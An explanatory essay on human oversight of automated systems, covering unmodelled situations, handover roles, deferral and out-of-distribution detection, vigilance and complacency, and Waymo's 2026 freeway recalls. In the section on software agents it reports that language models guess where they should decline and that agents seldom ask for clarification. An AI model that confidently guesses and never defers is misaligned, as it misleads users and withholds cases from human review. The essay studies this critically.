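# Human oversight, handover and human-machine collaboration in situations an automated system was not built for

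## Why people are kept for situations the designers did not foresee

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person responsible for a machine that does most of a job by itself. An autopilot flies most of an airliner's route while two pilots sit at the controls. A driverless taxi carries passengers across a city while staff in an office stand by to help. Hospitals use software to read scans but leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Companies let software agents (programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks) run until a step needs a person's approval.

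In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons for keeping people in automated systems that are unrelated to unforeseen situations: automating part of the work may cost more than the product justifies, and the public may refuse a high-risk system with no human in it. Those who favor keeping people for safety usually argue that the machine will eventually meet a situation its designers did not foresee, and that a person will know what to do.

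### What counts as an unmodelled situation

When a police officer at a junction waves traffic through a red light, a human driver obeys the officer. An automated car might have rules and training data that cover red lights, but cover police officers only as pedestrians to avoid. It would then have no basis for obeying the officer over the light. This is an unmodelled situation, meaning one that the system's designers, rules or training data did not provide for.

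Three other kinds of problem can occur at the same junction. If a camera fails as the car approaches, that is a component fault. If the camera works but the software classifies a plainly red light as green, that is an ordinary error on a case the designers provided for. If a power cut has darkened the signals, the case is rare but foreseen. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat dead signals as four-way stops, according to Fortune (2025). Designers can address these problems with a spare camera, a better classifier and a written rule respectively, but they cannot write a rule for a case that nobody has thought of.

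In practice, the line between foreseen and unforeseen situations is less clear. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo said the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. There was a rule for a single junction without working signals, but apparently none for a whole fleet meeting such junctions at the same time.

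Whether a situation is unmodelled also depends on the system. Waymo says it trains its cars on hand signals, according to Driving.co.uk's *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*, so those cars are at least partly prepared for the officer at the junction. The car in that story still hesitated in front of a traffic officer, then turned round and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds, by the company's account. In Los Angeles, another Waymo drove into an active crime scene and could not follow an officer's directions to leave, Fortune reported. Press accounts don't show whether that car met a gap in its training or made an error on something it had trained for, and the officer could not have seen the difference.

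A related idea is the design domain, the conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. For vehicles, the usual term is "operational design domain". ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the source of most of the car industry's vocabulary, gives as examples a feature for dense traffic on access-controlled freeways and another for a marked-out part of a city centre. A snowstorm may take a car out of its domain, and software can in principle detect this because a domain is a list of conditions. The officer's wave can come on a clear day, well inside the domain, with every part of the car in order. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, lists a system failure and, for some features, an exit from the domain as the triggers for a fallback. The wave appears to be neither,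 so it is hard to describe in the standard vocabulary.

### Why every design leaves gaps

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertainties that the computer can reason about explicitly. For example, an automated car cannot tell whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, but its model includes that possibility, so it can assign a probability and slow down. Unknown unknowns are aspects of the world that the models leave out altogether, so the computer cannot assign them a probability. Dietterich also distinguishes them from inaccuracies in what is modelled, such as a robot's slightly wrong estimate of its own position.

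A system can therefore be far outside its knowledge and show no sign of uncertainty. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* notes that machine learning systems do not necessarily register unknown kinds of input as uncertain.

Could designers not go on adding to the model until nothing is missing? Dietterich thinks not, and part of his reason is an old result of AI research about actions. Nobody can list all the preconditions of an action (the "qualification problem"). A car starts if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and also if there is no potato in the tail pipe. Nor can anybody list all of an action's consequences (the "ramification problem"). The rest of his reason is statistical. He sums up the theory of machine learning, roughly, as

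error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule of thumb, a model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to keep the same error rate, and a model of everything would need an extremely large amount. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

Dietterich's arguments support the claim that some cases will remain outside a system's models and that nobody can list them in advance, which is probably enough to justify keeping people. They do not show that the gaps must stay as wide as they are. Dietterich himself recommends expanding the models, but warns that each addition may introduce an error that inference then spreads. Training cars on hand signals is one such expansion.

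### Four roles for a person

A person can work with an automated system in four ways. One is supervision, in which the person watches the system act by itself and can intervene. For example, a driver supervises a car by watching the road while the car steers and brakes.

Another is taking over. In a handover, control passes from the machine to a person. The takeover is the person's part in this, and a takeover request is the system's signal for the person to take control.

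A human adviser leaves the automated system in control. For example, a robotaxi that has stopped in front of a closed lane can send camera images to an office, where a worker confirms that it may go around. SAE International (2021), the engineers' association behind the driving standard, counted the new terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" among the more important changes in that year's edition. Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a vehicle that keeps control of its own movements. In remote driving, the remote person steers, brakes or accelerates directly, which makes it a form of takeover.

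In joint work, a person and a machine share the task throughout, so there is no handover. For example, a surgeon may operate through a robot that scales down and steadies the surgeon's hand movements. A doctor reading a scan together with software is a looser example.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" match these roles only roughly. In common use, a person is in the loop if the system cannot proceed without that person's action, and on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it. By these definitions, a person working jointly with the machine is in the loop, and a supervisor is on the loop. An adviser is in the loop while the machine waits for an answer, and a person who was on or outside the loop enters it by taking over. However, writers use the phrases inconsistently. Dietterich uses "in the loop" wherever a person and a computer form one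 joint agent, including in surgery, weapons and possibly self-driving cars.

The SAE driving levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), define the person's role in a car. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, but the person is still the driver and must watch the road and step in when needed. At Level 3, the system does all the driving inside its design domain but relies on a "fallback-ready user". *DDT fallback-ready user* (Connected Automated Driving, 2025) defines this as a qualified person who is able to drive and is receptive to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on such a user, so the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop.

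ISO/SAE explicitly defines the roles in its levels of driving automation as expected roles. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. A level therefore specifies who should respond when something goes wrong, but not whether they will.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" examines whether people will cope with situations the designers did not foresee. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the expected one.

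She argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate the operator away, but can automate only the tasks he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, for which nobody may have planned any support. These tasks include handling abnormal conditions, so the more advanced the control system, the more may depend on the person the designer considered unreliable.

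Automation typically leaves the operator two tasks, monitoring and takeover, and Bainbridge finds a problem with each. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the job to begin with, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

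To take over from an automated system, an operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Someone who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out, which Bainbridge called "working storage". This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of what the process was doing. The broader term now is situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has only been watching has much less of it, has skills that fade with disuse, and must take over when something is already wrong. Automation therefore leaves the operator with what Bainbridge called "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

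Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the designers count on the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and gives no figure for how often takeovers fail. The argument is also limited, because her conclusion grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time and attributes the difficulty to time pressure. If she is right, her argument counts most against relying on people for sudden takeovers, and much less against relying on an adviser who can think for a minute while the machine is stopped.

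Later reviewers have mostly agreed with Bainbridge. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016 and judged that the problems persisted despite the research it had inspired. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, drew much of his evidence from accident investigations. These are good evidence that a mechanism is real but poor evidence of how common it is, because investigators seldom examine flights that a crew quietly rescued. A practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, finds that most of her observations also fit current AI-based automation, but it is commentary and contains no new data.

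Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that designs work only because people adapt, and that human variability makes up for the differences between the work designers imagined and the work as it is. They cite anaesthetic teams who, before each heart operation, went through an elaborate routine of their own to make a new monitoring system show what they needed. They also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. The cases fit Bainbridge's limit fairly well, since the anaesthetists improvised beforehand on equipment they could inspect, while the pilots had neither the time nor the knowledge to do the same.

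### The argument as a list of premises

Written out, the case for the human safeguard needs all of the following.

1. No design covers every situation that the system will meet.
2. When such a situation arises, the machine or a person recognises it.
3. A person can come in soon enough to affect the outcome.
4. That person can cope with the situation.
5. The person gives the machine's output the right weight, neither obeying nor ignoring it wholesale.
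6. The person has the authority and the means to act.

If the six premises hold, a system that includes a person will handle unmodelled situations better than the machine alone. Dietterich's reasoning makes the first premise hard to deny. The other five are empirical, and whether they are true will depend on the job, the machine and the role.

All five conditions must also hold together, which is easy to forget when each one sounds likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest. All five would then hold in 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of cases. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because someone who notices late also has less time and a poorer grasp of what is happening. Clustered failures would leave more cases with no failure at all, so the true figure could be higher than 59 per cent, though no higher than the figure for the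 condition least likely to hold.

### Stopping instead

An automated system can often stop instead of handing over control. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer where shutting down is simple and cheap. The equivalent for vehicles is the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot be completed. A car that could not interpret the officer's wave could pull over and wait for help, so the premises about time and coping would matter much less. The premise about recognition would still matter, because the car would have to detect that something was unusual before it pulled over.

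How safe the stop is depends on where it happens. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. The Center counts the stop if the driveshaft has snapped or a blizzard has closed the road, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer has destroyed the sensors the car needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the system has failed. Part of the level scheme depends on this distinction. If "minimal risk" meant whatever state a given system can reach, any car that reliably stopped somewhere would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer be a separate category.

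Regulators have not settled where a driverless car should stop when it cannot continue. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Proposed guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping in lane as a possible end state, along with stopping on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. SAE International's April 2026 proposal, *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. A definition would be useful because driverless cars have blocked roads in San Francisco and, according to Fortune, a Waymo blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting in March 2026.

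Some systems cannot stop. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine must keep stable and flying until it lands. If the autopilot drops out over an ocean, the crew get the aircraft in whatever state it is in, and the assumptions that they have enough time and can cope must hold at that moment. She also considered failures that happen too quickly for a person to respond, within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

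## Recognising that a situation lies outside the design

A machine can call for help or pull over only if it first detects that something is unusual. Without a call, even a skilled, rested and ready person never sees the case. Engineers call it deferral when a machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule for deferral compares two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the machine gets the case at hand wrong, and L the cost of an error. Let c be the cost of asking, which covers the person's time and the delay, and h the probability that the person gets the case wrong. A machine that acts alone has an expected cost of pL. A machine that asks pays c for certain, plus an expected hL for the person's mistakes. It should therefore ask when

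pL > c + hL

Dividing by L gives a threshold for p of c/L + h. If an error causes a loss of 100 units (L), a question causes a loss of 1 (c), and the person errs once in 200 cases (h = 0.005), the threshold is 0.01 + 0.005, or 1.5 per cent. The machine should ask if its chance of error is 2 per cent, but go ahead if it is 1 per cent.

However, the machine has only an estimate of p, its chance of error. Suppose its true chance of error in some situation is 30 per cent, but it estimates 0.1 per cent. On that estimate, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 units and asking has a loss of 1.5, so it acts. It will do so every time the situation recurs, with a true expected loss of 30 units each time, twenty times the loss from asking.

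Asking about every case would avoid this, but it would lead to a larger total loss than never asking. Suppose ten out of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar ones like the case above, and the machine's chance of error in the rest really is 0.1 per cent. If the machine always acts alone, the expected loss is about 1,300 units, of which 300 come from the ten unfamiliar cases. If it always asks, the loss is 15,000. If it asks about exactly those ten cases, the loss is about 1,014, so nearly all the value of asking comes from picking the right cases.

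The rule treats h as fixed, though a situation that is strange to the machine may also be strange to the person. If h rose to 0.2, the machine should ask only above 21 per cent. The rule also assumes that the machine can safely wait for an answer, which is reasonable for a scan on a hospital server but not for a car travelling at 70 miles an hour.

### From Chow's rule to novelty detection

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives an earlier form of the rule, for a character-recognition machine that may refuse to classify a character. Chow showed that, for any given rate of refusals, the machine makes the fewest errors if it refuses whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a fixed threshold. This is the deferral rule with h set to zero, as if whoever handled the refused characters never made a mistake. Chow assumed that the designer knows the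 true probability of each possible answer and that the list of possible answers is complete.

Designers of modern systems rarely know those probabilities. In selective prediction, they instead use a trained model's confidence score and choose the threshold by testing the model on held-out examples. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this method to a standard collection of photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. The method could guarantee an error rate of 2 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence, while the model still answered almost 60 per cent of the time. The guarantee depends on future images coming from the same source as the held-out ones, so it does not hold in an unmodelled situation.

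A model can also learn when the person is likely to do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed this approach, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly*. In the rule, h now varies from case to case. A model that reads scans might keep a type of case on which it is mediocre, because doctors are worse, and hand over another type that doctors handle well. To learn this, the model needs a record of what people decided on similar cases and how those decisions turned out, and no such record exists for a situation that nobody has met.

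Out-of-distribution detection comes closest to the problem of unmodelled situations. It tests whether an input is unlike the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried the simplest detector, which treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input. It worked better than chance, since confidence tended to be lower on errors and on unfamiliar inputs. But when they gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it classified the noise as a digit with 91 per cent confidence.

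A standard classifier can be confident about an input unlike its training data, partly because it divides 100 per cent among the categories it has. A digit classifier, for example, cannot assign any probability to "not a digit". Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) found a further cause in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. The networks they studied, a very common kind, compute a score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities. Far from the training data, the scores change along straight lines, so the gap between the top score and the others almost always keeps growing, and confidence can rise as the input gets stranger. With two categories and a gap of g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), so a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 7 gives 99.9 per cent.

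A system that models its inputs directly and flags improbable ones can still miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

These are old results on small images, and researchers have since built better detectors, but they disagree about whether better detectors can solve the problem. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a flaw that tuning cannot remove. A classifier that separates cats from dogs has learned only the features that distinguish them, so it can give a confident answer for a picture of an aeroplane that happens to have some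 of those features. A detector can also flag too much. Every street scene is new in some way, with different light or an unfamiliar van, and flagging every difference would trigger constant requests for help. The detector has to pick out the differences that matter for driving, which may be as small in the image as a row of cones.

### Whether software agents stop to ask

More capable language models may not be better at declining to answer, even though their ability to put doubts into words seems to give them an advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench*, on questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out something essential. Larger models did little better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, by 24 per cent on average. Newer models have since replaced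 those tested, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but the reasoning result is still a cause for caution.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This is Chow's threshold expressed as a scoring rule. It would change the incentive to guess, but a model with bad estimates of its own accuracy would still guess when it should say "I don't know".

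In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on agents that carry out tasks. They removed details from descriptions of software faults and gave the agents a simulated user who could supply the missing details. Agents that asked did much better, but the agents tended not to ask unless their instructions encouraged it, and they were poor at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones.

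Data from real use look more favourable. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the company's coding agent asked for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, and more often than users interrupted it. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and the study did not establish whether the agent asked in the cases that most needed it. Missing details in a request are also fairly easy to notice, while an agent that has misread a situation altogether may see no reason to ask.

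### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway service in 2026 shows the problem on public roads. The company began freeway rides in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It described the reasons in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The filing covers thirteen events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and it decided on the recall on 8 June.

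Waymo does not say whether any of the thirteen cars requested help, either in its filing of 17 June or in the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it submitted on 2 July. The public record therefore does not show whether the cars failed to request help, or requested it and got no useful answer in time. Waymo's cars can request help, and did so during the San Francisco blackout and in a school-bus case.

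The causes Waymo gives make it plausible that at least some of the cars did not call for help. One is that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, in which case nothing would have prompted a call. The other is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car may have detected the cones and still treated the closed lane as the safer place to be. An earlier recall, over flooded roads, is a clearer example of this second kind of failure, in which the car detects a hazard but responds wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

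Construction zones in general fall within the design of Waymo's system. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its vehicles safely navigate them more than 10,000 times a day. That is roughly 380,000 passages between 11 April and 18 May, or about one reported incursion for every 29,000. The true rate on freeways was probably higher, because the 10,000 appears to include zones on other roads.

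The average also does not show that the failures were clustered, with twelve of the thirteen events falling on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas a mixed group of human drivers would probably have made different ones. A system can have a tiny error rate over all construction zones and a very high one at a particular arrangement of signs and cones. If its confidence reflects the overall rate, it will greatly underestimate its risk of error at that arrangement, like the machine that estimated 0.1 per cent when the true figure was 30 per cent.

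Waymo's June remedy dealt with several of these weaknesses. The new software was to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing on suspicion is sensible because it gives the car more time to be sure, with little downside. Waymo also reported operational changes to keep cars out of planned zones and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered one. This suggests that staff could previously do less for such a car, though it does not establish what they did in April or May. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

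In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026) had already questioned how the company validated its rapid fixes and asked why it had not treated them as recalls from the start. His doubts proved at least partly justified. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the company's later filings.

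On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo came up behind a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can clear the road ahead. The first time Hogan met one, he had never heard of the manoeuvre and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because it was clear from the police car's weaving and lights that he should not pass. The Waymo tried to get round and, according to TecnoAndroid, briefly entered the shoulder before officers blocked that gap too.

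The traffic break is closer to an unmodelled situation than the cones are, although no public information establishes whether Waymo had trained its cars for one. No signs or road markings indicate a traffic break. Hogan had no rule to follow, but he worked out what the officers wanted. A driver who could not work that out would at least have noticed something odd.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all state freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). He also told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). For the ban to be lifted, Waymo must provide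 evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, which TecnoAndroid says appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributed it to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Press accounts of this filing do not mention any request for help either. Until the remedy is ready, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. This is cruder than getting the software to recognise closures,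 which it does unreliably, but a car can easily check on a map whether a road is a freeway.

The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and stopped at the line. Its view of the officer was then briefly blocked, and a collision followed. The car had recognised the situation correctly but apparently didn't keep track of the officer while its view was blocked. A human driver remembers that an officer hidden by a passing lorry is still there. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

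Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel, they have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If these figures are right, a fleet that seriously mishandles some situations can still be safer overall than the drivers it replaces. But the comparison is the company's own, and it counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone. To judge the incursions fairly, we would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

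### Who else can notice

When an automated system does not request help, someone else may see that it should have, and passengers are the closest. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco in May when their Waymo failed to merge and drove through the cones into a construction lane. Slade saw the signs, the lights and the police at once. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he describes the car speeding at 70 miles an hour for roughly 20 seconds, which would have covered some 600 metres. He could not get into the driver's seat, and "no one was picking up". A Waymo representative spoke to the couple after the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

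Slade's earlier account was different. In a post that Guessing Headlights (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "a remote operator or something" spoke to them just before the trouble and told them to keep their seatbelts on. SFist reported this as a remote operator taking over the vehicle, which goes well beyond his words. If a member of staff was speaking to them before the car reached the cones, then someone or something had flagged a problem, and the failure was one of advice or timing. If the voice was a recording, or if he misremembered the order of events, the car may have had no human help at any point. Waymo's filings do not describe individual rides, so they do not settle which version is right.

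Police officers noticed too, but had little more power than the passengers. Slade recalled officers shouting "Stop Waymo" at the car, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. On Interstate 280, the Highway Patrol succeeded by steering patrol cars into the Waymo's path, where it could be trusted to recognise them as obstacles. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with the company about the incident.

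Most other ways of getting a noticed error corrected are slow. When police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had no driver to ticket, so they contacted the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) explained that a state law taking effect in July 2026 lets officers report such violations to the DMV. People in another car filmed the Waymo at the traffic break, and millions watched the video. Reports like these can lead to changes in the software or the permit, but they cannot help the car that is in trouble. TecnoAndroid counted three more closed-lane incidents in the fleet on 9 November, after officers had blocked the Waymo on 6 November and before the state acted.

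Road agencies can notice roadwork zones earlier than anyone because they plan where the zones will be. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that agencies are already working to feed roadwork information into data exchanges that connect directly to vehicles. Such a feed might have kept the six cars in Phoenix out of zones that crews had planned in advance. It would help less with a traffic break, which officers start when they find debris on the road, unless a patrol car could send the same warning as it pulled out.

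## Keeping watch over a system that rarely fails

If a machine does not signal a problem, passengers or police officers may notice it by chance. Many systems instead rely on someone whose job is to watch for problems, such as a safety driver in a test car or an operator in a control room. This person may watch for weeks without finding anything wrong.

Psychologists describe two ways in which people get worse at monitoring a system that rarely fails. The vigilance decrement means that people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. It affects even lookouts who have no automation, and rest breaks reduce it. Complacency means checking a system too little because it has been reliable. It comes from experience with the system, so even a well-rested operator can be complacent at the start of a shift.

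### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his "Clock Test", participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report when it occasionally took a double step.

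*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams, reports that detection accuracy in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. He also found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved detection. Later experiments on many other tasks found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

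The decline may sometimes reflect a growing reluctance to report anything rather than a loss of alertness, since false reports also become rarer during a watch. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance, called the response criterion, from sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal. In many studies, only the criterion changed. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

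A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to rare signals. Let p be the proportion of events that are signals. An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a signal only if the evidence is more than

(1 − p)/p

times as likely with a signal as without one. If one event in ten is a signal, the threshold is 9, and if one in 1,000 is, the threshold is 999. Someone who starts a watch expecting frequent signals and learns that they are rare should therefore demand stronger evidence, and will miss more of them. The formula treats a miss and a false report as equally costly. If a miss costs 999 times as much, the threshold in the second case falls back to 1, so it matters whether an employer treats a needless intervention as a serious mistake.

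### Complacency

Aviation safety analysts used "complacency" as a category for incidents long before anyone had measured its effect on performance. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first evidence of that effect, from two experiments with 40 participants in total.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had earlier described what appears to be one of these experiments. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 used a simple flight simulation, in which they kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Each 10-minute block had 16 gauge faults. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge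 and press a key. The experimenters had told all the participants that the software was not completely reliable.

For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, participants with varying software caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and their lead grew over the 12 blocks. After the fourth block they caught more than 80 per cent, while detection in the constant-reliability group remained low. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved, but did not catch up.

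The vigilance decrement cannot explain this difference, because both groups watched for the same time. The faults were also easy enough to see, since Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected them very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Detection suffered when people had other work to do and the software seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

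### Why better automation can worsen the watch

Many writers on automation conclude that people monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is. The gauge experiment supports this only indirectly. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in monitoring between participants whose software caught 14 faults in every block and those whose software caught nine. Monitoring depended instead on whether the software's reliability stayed the same. But the reliability of a machine that works 99.9 per cent of the time can vary only slightly, so its user is almost never reminded to check. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities of 99 per cent and above, but they did not test reliabilities that high.

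Vigilance research supports this more directly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. People who first practise with rare signals also do worse later, even if signals become frequent. Months of monitoring a dependable machine may therefore prepare people poorly for when it starts to fail.

A more reliable machine can make the whole system safer even if its operator then misses a larger share of failures. Suppose a machine fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten, so one goes uncaught. Engineers then reduce the failures to one in 1,000 hours, and the operator starts missing half. On average, 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours now go uncaught, so the system is safer. But if the operator had originally missed only one failure in 100, uncaught failures would have risen from 0.1 to 0.5. Whether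 better automation makes the system safer therefore depends partly on how reliably the operator caught failures before.

### Alarms in place of watching

With an alarm, people don't have to search for faults and only need to respond when it sounds. How quickly they respond is a separate problem. When faults are rare, most alarms will be false, even if the detector is very accurate.

Suppose a detector checks a machine once a minute, and a fault is present in one check in 10,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. The probability that an alarm is real is

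(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or about one in a hundred. There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so staff would get roughly one real alarm and 100 false ones every week. People often stop using alarms with a record like this.

The designer can make the detector less sensitive, but then it will miss more faults. If this cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of normal checks and detection to 90 per cent of faults, about one alarm in 12 would be real. Staff would get only ten false alarms a week, but the detector would miss one fault in ten instead of one in 100.

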